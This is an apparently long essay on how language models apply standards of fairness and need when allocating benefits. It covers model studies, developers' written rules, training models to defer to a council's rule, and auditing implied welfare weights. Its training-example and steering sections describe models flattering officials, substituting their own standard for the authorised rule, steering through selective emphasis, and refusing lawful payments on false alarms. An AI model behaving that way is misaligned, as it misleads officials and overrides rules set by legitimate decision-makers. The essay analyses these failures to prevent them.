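### Justice in the treatment of rare diseases

In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 short cases about patients with real rare diseases. GPT-4.1 wrote the cases, and reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked them. In each case, the model had to choose between two defensible options without explaining why. Each option had a label, hidden from the models, for one of four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's own decision, improving the patient's health, avoiding harm, or justice, which here means sharing scarce resources fairly.

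All 11 models chose justice more often than any other principle. When justice was an option, they chose it between 57% (Qwen3-14B) and 70% (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B) of the time.

The study distinguishes four kinds of justice:

- Need considers whether other patients are sicker or worse off.
- Equity considers barriers, such as distance or language, that keep some patients from getting care.
- Equality considers whether a very expensive therapy, costing perhaps $2 million a year, is justified when it uses up a disproportionate share of a limited budget.
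- Overall benefit considers results for all patients with rare diseases.

Equality was the most common standard in the models' justice-based choices, ahead of need and equity. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to how ill patients are.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The study reports cases where justice conflicted with other principles, such as respecting the patient's decision, but none where equality conflicted with need. Equality may have come up more often partly because more of the cases offered it. Since no doctors or patients answered the same questions, we don't know whether people would have chosen differently.

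### Why one study finds efficiency and another equality

Differences between the models can't explain much of the conflict, because both the town study and the medical study tested versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. But the studies' tasks and instructions had little in common.

| | Paid work | Treasure | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's job | Assign tasks to others over about 100 rounds | Judge its own share | Make one decision about a patient |
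| The instruction | Allocate "fairly and efficiently" | Say whether the share is acceptable, or whether to swap | Answer A or B |
| What counts as equality | Everyone gets the same number of tasks | No test of strict equality; the closest is that nobody envies anyone else | No therapy takes a disproportionate share of the budget |
| What equality costs | Fewer correct answers for the money | Nothing in total | A patient may go without treatment |

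The town and the hospital differ most in what the researchers count as equality. In the town, equality costs money because it means hiring weaker workers, while in the hospital it saves money. Suppose a committee refuses one patient a $2 million therapy and spends the money on treating 200 others at $10,000 each. Zhao and colleagues could count the refusal as equality, but an economist who wanted the most health for the money might well make the same decision.

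So a model that always chose the most benefit for the money could appear to favour efficiency in the town and equality in the hospital. The studies' results are compatible with this explanation but don't establish that any model reasons this way. Neuman makes a similar point about models that recommend redistribution, which might be prioritising the worst off, maximising welfare, or repeating answers that sound equitable.

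The instructions probably matter too. The mayors had to consider two aims and received figures for both, whereas the medical prompt stated no aim. Neither study is a reliable guide to what a model will do when a benefit office asks it to be "fair" without defining the word.

### How the wording changes the standard

Shi and colleagues also limited nine models to a one-sentence explanation for each assignment. Inequality rose in eight of them. DeepSeek-V3's Gini coefficient, for example, rose from 0.41 to 0.58. The researchers interpret this as models becoming more utilitarian when they reason less. But returns rose in only five models. The other four became both less equal and less efficient, which a utilitarian would not want. Inequality also rose slightly in o3, even though its answers didn't get shorter, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

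Brevity doesn't explain the results of the medical study either. Its models answered with a single letter, which should have made them less egalitarian if short answers have the effect Shi and colleagues describe.

Social pressure had a more consistent effect. The researchers gave ten models prompts containing a promise of rewards for equal distributions, a threat of penalties for unequal ones, evidence and norms in favour of fairness, or a statement that fairness is valuable in itself.

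| Added to the prompt | Average change in fairness | Average change in return |
|---|---|---|
| Promised rewards | +0.08 | −7.28 |
| Threatened penalties | +0.08 | −6.26 |
| Evidence and norms | +0.03 | −2.69 |
| Fairness as a value in itself | +0.02 | −1.03 |

Threats raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23, about the same as the gap between the most and least equal of the 20 models. So whoever writes a system's prompt can affect the distribution as much as whoever chooses the model.

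The form of the question also matters. In the treasure study, people accepted 73% of shares when asked whether their share was acceptable, but kept only 31% when they could swap. Phi-4's rate fell similarly, from 63% to 26%. GPT-5.6 Terra's hardly changed, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25% to 46%.

Han and colleagues used another model to classify the reasoning that three of the models wrote out. When the models were shown only their own share and asked whether it was acceptable, their reasoning was mostly about whether it came to a quarter of the total. When they could swap, it was mostly about what they would gain. An official who asks whether B has enough and one who asks whether the money should go to A or B may likewise get answers based on different standards.

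Changing the story usually made little difference, but some models' answers changed a lot in the setting closest to a benefit scheme. When the pirates became refugees dividing disaster supplies, and each saw only their own share, Phi-4's acceptance of shares worth at least a quarter fell from 100% to 27%. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more lenient, accepting 38% of shares one item short of a quarter, up from 8%.

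In the medical cases, the models' choices seemed to depend on who was deciding. Zhao and colleagues found that the odds of the GPT models they analysed respecting the patient's own decision were 5.7 times as high when an individual was in charge as when a committee was. They call this an authority bias.

The cases differed in other ways, though. A committee was the decision-maker in 324 of the 357 responses where justice was an option. So when a committee decided, the patient's own decision probably competed mostly with justice, the principle the models favoured most, and when an individual decided, it probably competed with principles they favoured less. Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing only the decision-maker in each case.

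### Training a model on people's answers

Han and colleagues tried to bring two models closer to human judgement by fine-tuning them, or training them further, on 1,190 of the human answers. They tested the models on 310 answers about other divisions.

Phi-4 did better on the questions about whether a share was acceptable, but only because it now answered yes to all of them. It didn't improve on the questions about swapping, and Gemma 3's accuracy on those fell by more than 40%. The models had learned to give the most common human answer instead of reproducing the range of human answers. The researchers conclude that the available sets of human judgements are too small.

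The measure of success also favours copying the majority answer. If seven people in ten accept a share, a model that always answers yes matches 70% of the answers. A model that answers yes at random 70% of the time reproduces the split exactly, but matches only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Where possible, the researchers also ran models on a setting that makes them give their most likely answer, so even a model that had learned the 70–30 split perfectly would answer yes every time. We could test whether a model has learned how much people disagree by asking it what proportion would accept the share.

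### Where a model would draw the line

None of the three studies measures where a model sets the threshold for having enough. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines a formal test of sufficiency, which a decision process passes if the expected benefit to every group is above a threshold, t. To apply the test, someone has to supply t. Shi and colleagues don't say how many tasks a townsperson needs to make a living, and Zhao and colleagues don't say what level of health is enough.

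The treasure study comes closer, because "acceptable" means nearly the same as "enough" and some models' judgments change sharply at a quarter of the treasure. But a quarter is a fraction of whatever is being divided. If A, B and C split the £300 payment equally, each gets more than a quarter, yet B ends up with £1,050, which is £150 below the official line. Han and colleagues also deliberately left out need, and the models judged their own shares instead of advising on other people's.

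A fourth study, *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a direct test. It repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of five AI agents told to behave like college students. The agents discussed the same four principles for sharing income and had to agree unanimously on one.

| Groups | Highest average above a floor | Highest possible lowest income | Another principle | No agreement |
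|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 groups of people | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 33 groups of Gemini models | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 33 groups of other US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 33 groups of Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |

The Gemini groups favored the floor even more than people did. They also reached agreement more often, but part of that difference may come from the early votes in the Polish experiment, where seven groups failed to agree.

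The Chinese models split almost evenly between a floor and Rawls's principle of making the lowest income as high as possible. Choices also varied by language in a further test with Gemini models. In English, 30 of 34 groups chose the floor, and 27 did in Mandarin, but only 17 did in Spanish, where 15 groups failed to agree. A government asking which principle to adopt could therefore get a different answer if it switched suppliers or translated the question.

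These results are also dated, because developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest in any of the four studies. In the treasure study, the newest model agreed with people less often than the much smaller Phi-4 did, which gives little reason to assume that later models are closer to human judgement, though they might be.

Human groups that voted for a floor set it at very different levels. Deck and colleagues report which principle each AI group chose, but not the level of any floor the groups agreed on. Publishing any such levels would be an easy first step towards finding out what these models treat as enough.

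## How a model could be trained to defer

Without a rule to follow, a model uses the standard it learned in training, which can vary with the supplier, the language and the wording of the question. A council that has adopted a rule needs a model that will follow that rule even when the model's default would give a different answer. Developers mostly shape this behaviour with written rules, but researchers have also tried training models to handle many value systems and to learn from groups of people.

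### What developers' written rules say

OpenAI rewrote its public rulebook, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that under the new version, a model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and it shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That could be a problem when a council tells a model to help residents "in greatest need", because the model might use its judgement to supply its own definition of need. But the new Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should point out consequences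 the person may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them. Asking the council what it means by need would satisfy both instructions.

When instructions conflict, OpenAI's own rules take priority over those of the operator (the business or public body that builds a service on the model), and the operator's take priority over the user's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that a user's hints can change the model's tone, but only an explicit instruction can override its default of objectivity.

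This order suits a benefit office quite well. If the council puts its rule in the operator's instructions, an official who feels sorry for B can't change the rule just by saying so. But the order depends on who set up the software, not on who has the right to set the standard. If a contractor builds the tool and makes up a threshold, the model may follow the contractor even when the official describes the council's rule correctly.

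Anthropic's equivalent document for its model, Claude, is *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and to try to present several perspectives where there is no moral consensus. Operators can change these defaults. Claude also shouldn't be deliberately vague to avoid controversy, so it couldn't just reply that A, B and C all have a point.

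An example from Askell and Carlsmith shows how a model can defer without pretending to agree. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because context makes clear that the answer is about the practice of tarot. Similarly, a model can report that A comes first under the council's rule without claiming that the rule is right. They also ask for more care where an answer could do harm, which is a good reason for the model to name the rule each time.

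Rules about political opinions may not help if a request doesn't look political. Of the US conversations that Anthropic analysed for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. When an official asks a model to rank three claimants, the ranking depends on a contested view of what people are owed, though the official isn't asking for the model's political opinions either.

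### How a written rule gets into a model

An operator can include a rule in the text a model receives with every question. Training determines how reliably the model follows that text and what it does when the text doesn't cover a case. Anthropic uses its constitution to create artificial training examples and rank answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

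One method of this kind is Constitutional AI, which Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, include in their survey of training methods. In its original form, it works roughly like this:

1. Developers write a principle, such as "apply the scheme's published rule".
2. The model answers a practice question, criticises its answer against the principle and rewrites it.
3. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
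4. A model compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that fits the principle better.
5. A scoring model learns from these choices, and developers train the original model to give answers that score highly.

The scoring model usually learns from comparisons by using this formula:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − y))

Here x and y are the scores of answers X and Y. The formula predicts that each answer will win half the time if the scores are equal, and that X will win 88% of the time if x is 2 higher than y. The formula is the same if people compare the answers instead of a model.

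OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the rules, teach the wrong behaviour by accident, or miss unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then go wrong when the situation changes. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Spec as it could. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, though a small part of this comes from judging older models by newer rules.

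Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgement in a model rather than give it strict rules. But Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules work better when mistakes are serious enough that people need to predict and check what the model does. Benefit decisions meet that condition, though a model could still use judgement when explaining a decision to B or noticing that A's file is out of date.

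### Presenting the range of views, following one or matching a population

Pluralistic alignment means training AI models to represent or follow many value systems instead of one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three versions of it. Suppose 60% of residents would pay B, 30% would pay A and 10% would pay C.

| Version | What the model does when an official asks whom to pay | Where it fits |
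|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the range of reasonable answers, with the case for each | Comparing policies |
| Steerable pluralism | Applies whichever standard it has been told to use | Applying law |
| Distributional pluralism | Answers B 60% of the time, A 30% and C 10% | Estimating what a population thinks |

An adviser applying law needs steerable pluralism, because people in the same position should get the same answer. Distributional pluralism would work very badly here, because if 1,000 officials asked about these three people, about 600 would be told to pay B, 300 to pay A and 100 to pay C.

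A minister comparing income limits needs Overton pluralism. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable at a given time. That range can exclude a good argument or include a bad one, which is another reason for the model to justify each standard it includes. If the minister also wants to know how many people hold each view, the model should report the percentages and their source instead of imitating a randomly chosen resident. Models aren't very good at imitating populations anyway. Powdthavee found that models' estimates of life satisfaction varied too little from person to person.

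Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, an aim they call positive alignment. They warn that such a system could become paternalistic if it steers people towards a hidden idea of what is good for them. They therefore want users and communities to choose the goals themselves.

This principle is sensible for someone using a chatbot to plan their own life. But in a benefit office, the user is the official, and the claimant lives with the result. Letting the user choose would give the official a power that the law may not grant. The principle works better here if the community chooses, through a council or parliament, and the model follows that choice regardless of who is using it.

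The tests published so far measure only parts of this. In November 2025 Anthropic tested whether models were equally helpful to people on opposing sides of political questions. Fortune (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Developers have since replaced all of these models. The test requires less than Overton pluralism does, because a model could treat two political camps equally and never mention a standard that neither of them favours.

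*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, that produces a range of views by consulting several models, each trained to represent a community. Another model then combines their answers. This makes the system slower and more complicated, and the paper proposes training by reinforcement learning instead. If a minister used such a system, the combining step would also need monitoring, because the model that writes the summary determines how much space each community gets.

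*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) found no suitable test of steerable pluralism, so it adapted two existing datasets. Each question has several possible answers, and each answer is scored for the values it expresses. A tester can ask the model for a particular mixture of values and check whether the answer it chooses fits. Researchers could build a similar test for benefits by labelling each answer with its measure, threshold and weighting rule. The test would have to include standards that models tend not to use by default, since following a standard the model already favours is easy.

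### Learning from groups of people

Developers can also try to learn a rule from the people who will live under it. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at DeepMind did this with a game. In each round, one of four players received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, often much less than 10. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule determined how much each got back.

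The researchers first trained virtual players to play and vote as people did. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that the virtual players would vote for, and had real players compare it with rules that people had designed. The AI's rule won a majority of the votes.

Suppose one player puts 5 of their 10 coins into a shared fund, and three others each put in 1 of their 2. The fund then grows from 8 coins to 12.8. Dividing it in proportion to the coins each player put in would give the richer player 8 and the others 1.6 each. Dividing it by the fraction of their own coins each player put in would give everyone 3.2, since each put in half. The AI's rule was closer to the second method, and it paid almost nothing to players who put in much less than half of their coins.

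That is a reasonable way to treat people who could contribute and choose not to, but it would be a terrible rule for A if a disability prevented A from working. People voted for it in a game in which everyone had something to contribute, so their votes don't show what they would accept for people who have nothing to contribute.

Tessler and colleagues (2024) tried to help people write a shared statement instead. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, members of small groups wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to choose a draft. The members then criticised it, and the first model revised it.

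The research involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Views within groups also tended to converge, and the successful statements included points from both the minority and the majority. A council could use such a mediator to draft a standard for what counts as enough, but it would still have to ask people for a specific figure. People who agree to "a decent income for everyone" may have very different thresholds in mind, as the laboratory groups that voted for an income floor did.

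The third project put public input directly into training. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the statements that appealed to groups with different opinions into a constitution and trained a model on it.

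The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic was using at the time. The model trained on it did as well in language and maths tests as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less bias on each of nine social characteristics. The public also wanted answers to be accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities, and Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution it used for Claude in 2024.

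Since then, both companies have written their main documents themselves, with some outside input. Askell is the primary author of the current constitution. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people to judge chatbot answers and compared their choices with those of a model applying the Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time but diverged on political content, among other areas, so the average is less reassuring on a question like who deserves public money.

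### A training example with A, B and C

Suppose a council has set up two funds, each based on one of the two short capability lists that ranked A and B differently. The Participation Fund pays whoever lacks the most items on a list of three: enough food, a way to get about, and a social life. The Hardship Fund counts food, heating and housing instead. Councillors adopted both rules after a public debate.

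The training prompt contains both rules and the claimants' files, with the same facts as before. The official asks who should get the Participation Fund's £300 payment, and adds, "I've met B, and I think it should be B."

| Type of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Good | A comes first under the Participation Fund's rule, because A lacks two of the three things and B lacks one. The rule counts them equally, so going hungry counts no more than having few visitors. The Hardship Fund's rule would put B first, so B could apply there. |
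| Substitutes the model's own standard | B should get the payment. B can't afford enough food, and hunger is the most urgent problem anyone here has. |
| Flatters the official | You're right that B has the strongest case. You've met B, and the rule leaves room for your judgement. |

The good answer applies the authorised rule, states the main value judgement in it, and tells the official that another standard the council recognises would change the result. Councillors haven't changed the rule, and neither the model nor the official can change it for them, even if many people would find the argument about hunger more persuasive and it might be a reason for councillors to change the rule. The flattering answer is worse, because it also claims a discretion that the rule doesn't give.

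Developers can train the model to write the good answer, and can train the scoring model by pairing the good answer with each of the bad ones. They could add a bad answer that says only that all three claimants deserve sympathy.

It matters that the authorised rule puts A first, because B comes first under several standards, including lowest income. If the rule favoured B, a model that ignored it would often get the right answer anyway, and training would reward that answer. Mowshowitz similarly criticises many of the new Spec's examples for having answers so clearly right that they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

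One example isn't enough either, since a model could simply learn to answer A. Developers could write eight versions, pairing each of the two funds' rules with an official who favours A, B, C or nobody. The right answer depends only on which fund's rule applies.

| What the model has learned | Right answers for the Participation Fund | Right answers for the Hardship Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
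| Always choose the hungriest person | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Agree with the official, and choose B if the official has no favourite | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Other versions should leave out the rule, so that the model learns to ask who can decide. In some, every recognised standard should give the same answer, so that the model learns to say so briefly instead of adding a warning, because officials soon stop reading a warning that appears on every application.

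### When the majority outvotes A

Training a model on people's preferences can override minorities' views even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose 100 residents, ten of whom are disabled, compare an answer that deducts disability costs from income with one that ignores those costs.

| | Support among 90 non-disabled residents | Support among 10 disabled residents | Total | The two rates multiplied |
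|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the costs | 54 (60%) | 1 (10%) | 55 | 0.06 |
| Deduct the costs | 36 (40%) | 9 (90%) | 45 | 0.36 |

If residents split 55–45 in favour of the answer that ignores the costs, that answer leads by only 0.2 under the scoring formula. But a model trained hard to get the highest score will give it nearly every time, even though only a narrow majority of residents preferred it. The score also doesn't record who was in the minority, or that they knew more about the subject. Han and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned Phi-4 on people's judgements and it began to give the most common answer every time.

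The 2023 public constitution used a scoring method that helps with this. It multiplied together each statement's rates of agreement in different groups, with a small adjustment for groups with few votes. In the table, deducting the costs easily scores highest by this method. However, the software grouped people by their voting patterns, not by characteristics such as disability. Disabled residents who disagreed about most other things might be spread across several groups, and the method would then no longer protect them.

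A more reliable solution is to separate choosing the rule from grading the model's answers. Councillors can hear from disabled residents, take legal advice and decide whether to deduct the costs. The people who compare training answers then judge only whether each answer applies the council's rule correctly, so their own sympathies matter much less. The council may still not listen to A, but A knows whom to complain to.

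### Reciting several views and still steering

A model can mention every standard and still push the official towards one. It could say in one sentence that A comes first, then spend three paragraphs describing B's empty fridge. Even if every sentence were true, the official would be more likely to look for a way to pay B.

Developers know about this problem. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited steering users through selective emphasis or omission, as McKay describes in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. Askell and Carlsmith count selective emphasis as deception if it creates a false impression. The hard part is getting the model that grades the answers to detect selective emphasis.

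Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two models as graders of political even-handedness. In some pairs of answers, both political sides got real help, but one side's answer had better evidence or a clearer argument. Claude marked these pairs as uneven, while the other grader seems to have put less weight on such differences. A developer who trained with the more lenient grader could easily produce a model that helps both sides but argues better for one.

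A fixed format would do more to prevent steering than giving each standard equal length, because some standards deserve less space than others. In the example with A, B and C, the model could give one sentence each to the result, the reason, the main value judgement and any recognised standard that changes the result. That leaves little room to argue for B. Steering is harder to prevent when a minister is comparing reforms, because the answer needs to be longer.

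### Deferring to an unjust line

The most serious worry is that a model trained to defer will apply any rule it receives. Askell and Carlsmith report that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its other behaviour. A model trained on thousands of examples of following a council's rule over its own default may learn to respect public decisions or may just learn to obey. Its answers to those examples would look the same either way.

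Developers can include examples in which the two lessons lead to different answers. If a lawful rule ignores disability costs, they should reward the model for applying it and pointing out that A would fall below the line if those costs were counted. If the courts have permanently struck down a rule, developers should reward the model for refusing to apply it.

The published rules already support much of this. OpenAI's firm limits are partly meant to stop models from breaking the law. Askell and Carlsmith list ignoring court rulings among the illegitimate uses of power, and want Claude to say openly when it declines to help. In most other cases of doubt, they prefer that Claude raise concerns or decline instead of taking drastic action on its own.

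A model should usually raise a concern before it refuses, because when unlawful rules are rare, many of its objections will be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 requests involve an unlawful rule, and the model recognises 90 of them. If it also mistakes 1% of the lawful rules for unlawful ones, it will raise 999 false alarms, and about 92% of its objections will be wrong. Sending 999 unnecessary questions to a lawyer is a nuisance, but refusing those requests would stop 999 lawful payments.

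That leaves rules that are lawful but unjust. Askell and Carlsmith point out that people who seized power illegitimately used to need many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. Benefit offices have a milder version of this check. A caseworker who thinks a rule is cruel may look harder for an exemption, or complain to a manager until somebody changes the rule. A model that applied the rule to every case without comment would remove that check too.

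Caseworkers are kinder to the claimants they like, though. A model could preserve the useful part of that kindness by counting the people who fall just outside the rule for reasons such as disability costs, and reporting the total to the councillors who can change the rule. Developers would have to train the model to do this as well, because training it only to answer the official's question about A, B and C does not teach it to report anything to the council.

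## How to audit the standard a system applies

Training a model to follow a council's rule doesn't guarantee that it will, so someone has to check. Asking the model which standard it uses is a weak test, because it could describe the council's rule correctly and still rank claimants by another one. Even without AI, a ministry can intend to put the poorest first and still adopt a formula that doesn't. An auditor has to look at which claimants come first and then work out why.

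### Gaining more or being favoured

A group can rank high because its members gain more from the help, or because the system gives them a higher welfare weight. A welfare weight is how much a policy counts a gain to one person compared with an equal gain to another.

By the earlier estimates, £300 a month would add 0.54 points to B's life satisfaction and 0.30 to C's. Suppose an office considers only life satisfaction and pays B. It may give B's welfare more weight, or it may weight everyone equally and pay B because B gains more. It could even give C's welfare more weight, because B still comes first as long as C's weight is less than 1.8 times B's (0.54 divided by 0.30). To tell these apart, an auditor needs to know how much each person gains as well as who came first.

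### How to recover welfare weights from a ranking

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a method for separating the two explanations. They treat a policy as if it ranked households by the value of helping each one:

Sᵢ = wᵢ × (c + Σⱼ kⱼ gᵢⱼ)

Here gᵢⱼ is how much the help improves outcome j, such as health, for household i, and kⱼ is the value of that outcome under the policy. The constant c is the value of giving the help, regardless of what it achieves. The welfare weight wᵢ multiplies the total, so a household with a weight of 2 counts twice as much as a household with the same gains and a weight of 1.

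The method has three steps:

1. Estimate who benefits. Researchers compare households that received the help with similar ones that didn't, ideally in a randomised trial, and work out how the effect varies with characteristics such as income. This gives a predicted gain for every household.
2. Relate the gains to the ranking. The method allows for some error in the ranking, so the chance that household 1 ranks above household 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂)). Scoring models use the same formula to learn from comparisons.
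3. Search for the values of w, k and c that make the whole observed ranking most likely.

In the last step, favouritism alone can explain any ranking, because an auditor could give high weights to whoever ranks high and set every k to zero. To rule this out, the auditor needs a characteristic that affects how much households gain but that the policy has no reason to reward in itself. If two households differ only in that characteristic, any difference in their ranks shows how strongly the policy responds to gains. An auditor who can't find such a characteristic can instead assume some of the values, for example that every household counts equally, and estimate the rest.

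### What the ranking in PROGRESA implied

PROGRESA was a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they kept up school attendance or visits to the doctor. Policy documents emphasised relieving poverty and improving poor children's health and education. Officials ranked households by a poverty score. To create the score, they first classed each household as poor or not by its income per person, then built a formula to predict that classification from characteristics such as housing materials, occupation and indigenous language. Because the formula was meant to predict poverty, its designers could have built it without thinking about welfare weights.

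The government introduced the programme in stages, which made it possible to measure the gains. Of 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 chosen at random joined in 1998 and the other 186 joined in 2000. On average, the payments raised household consumption by about 16% and reduced young children's sick days by 0.165 a month per child. They had almost no effect on missed school days. Consumption rose much more in indigenous households than in others.

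Björkegren and colleagues analysed the ranking of 7,767 households with children. They used detailed household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, as the characteristics that affect gains but not welfare weights. The table compares their results with the views of Mexican residents they surveyed in 2023. The figures are natural logarithms, so 0 means no difference and a negative number means less priority or less weight.

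| Characteristic | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight | Weight residents would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.071 |
| Each extra household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.015 |
| Head of household finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.065 |

Being indigenous multiplied a household's priority by about 1.8, but the implied weight on its welfare was only 0.84 times that of a similar non-indigenous household (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.96). Indigenous households ranked high because they gained more from the programme, though a critic who saw only the ranking might accuse the programme of ethnic favouritism. Poorer, larger and less educated households also had priority, but most of theirs remains after allowing for gains.

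The results for outcomes are harder to interpret. The researchers estimate that 55% of the programme's value came from simply making the payment, about 45% from higher consumption, and less than 1% from health and schooling. Officials may still have cared about children's health. Families choose how to spend the money, so each k measures only how much more weight the policy gave an outcome than the families did. The estimates for health and schooling are also imprecise.

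### Whether residents would have chosen the same ranking

The researchers asked 429 Mexican residents which kinds of household should get help and which results mattered most. Residents gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others, but the programme's ranking implied less. They also valued children's health more than the ranking implied, and more than they expected parents to value it.

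VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), the researchers' own summary, is generous in describing the other preferences as broadly similar to the programme's. Residents gave much less weight than the programme did to whether the household head had little education, and the confidence intervals for income and household size include zero, so we can't be sure that residents wanted to favour poor or large families at all. They were also answering more than two decades after officials drew up the ranking.

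An auditor can also run the method in reverse, starting from a set of values and deriving the ranking. The single-outcome rows below use the programme's implied welfare weights but assign value to only one outcome. The last two columns give monthly averages per child.

| What the policy values | Priority for indigenous households | Priority for higher incomes | School days missed | Sick days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
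| Actual ranking | 0.606 | −0.237 | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Same outcomes, all households weighted equally | 1.987 | −0.183 | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Residents' preferences | 2.289 | −0.344 | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Only consumption | 2.372 | −0.375 | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Only schooling | −0.114 | 0.303 | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Only health | −0.023 | 0.178 | 0.172 | 0.600 |

A minister who cared only about schooling should pay richer families first, and one who cared only about consumption should strongly favour indigenous and poorer families. For health alone, the paper's text describes a ranking that largely preserves the priority for indigenous households, which contradicts the figure in its table, which is close to zero.

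Counting every household equally would have ranked indigenous households higher than the actual ranking did, which is why their implied weight is low. The average results in the residents' row are close to those of the actual ranking, but indigenous households get far more priority in it. Two policies can produce similar averages while paying different families, so an auditor should compare who gets paid as well as what the money achieves.

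### How far to trust the estimates

The finding that the programme gave indigenous households a lower weight is fragile. *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2021), an early draft, found a higher weight. In the published version, the estimate turns positive if the researchers measure consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or if they use only who was eligible instead of the full ranking. It also turns positive, at 0.062, for the revised poverty score that the government adopted in 2003. But in the alternative analyses of the original score that include consumption, the weight is still much smaller than the ranking suggests. So the ranking probably exaggerated any favour towards indigenous households, but the evidence that the programme disfavoured them is much weaker.

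The method also assumes that the policy either had no effect on unmeasured outcomes or gave them no weight. For example, families may have invested some of the money, which could raise their living standards later without appearing in this year's consumption. Some recipients shared the money with neighbours, and the trial couldn't show whether some kinds of household shared more than others. If officials responded to signs of need that the data don't include, and the neediest families also gained most, the method could wrongly attribute the officials' choices to concern about consumption.

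Even perfect estimates would show only which values fit the ranking. Officials who didn't know that indigenous families would gain more can't have intended the lower weight. Their intent matters for whether to blame them, but not for whether to change the formula. In practice, few benefit schemes begin with a randomised trial, and without one it is much harder to estimate who gains.

### Finding a model's switching point

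An auditor of a language model can avoid some of these problems by inventing claimants and changing one fact at a time, such as how much a claimant would gain. For example, the auditor can state that £300 would pay for all the food B lacks, then that it would pay for half, and see whether the model's choice changes.

A switching-point test uses the same idea to find where a model draws the line. In outline:

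1. Write a case about a healthy single adult who has applied for the £300 payment.
2. Make 25 copies that are identical except for monthly income, which runs from £800 to £2,000 in steps of £50.
3. Give each copy to the model 40 times, in separate conversations, and record how often it recommends the payment.
4. Fit a curve to the results.

The curve is:

P(recommend) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × y))

Here y is monthly income, and b controls how quickly the chance of a recommendation falls as income rises. The chance is half when a equals b × y, so the switching point is a/b. With the invented values a = 12 and b = 0.01, the model switches at £1,200. A second invented model with a = 120 and b = 0.1 switches at the same income, but its chance of a recommendation falls much faster around that point, so the two would treat people with incomes near £1,200 very differently.

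| Monthly income | Chance of a recommendation, b = 0.01 | Chance of a recommendation, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| £1,100 | 73% | Over 99.9% |
| £1,200 | 50% | 50% |
| £1,300 | 27% | Under 0.1% |
| £1,400 | 12% | Under 0.1% |

The first model would recommend paying about one in four people who are £100 over the line, and refuse about one in four who are £100 under it. That error rate is unacceptable for applying a legal threshold, even though the model's switching point is perfect. An audit should therefore limit errors as well as check the switching point. A model needs a b of at least 0.092 to be wrong no more than 1% of the time about people £50 from the line.

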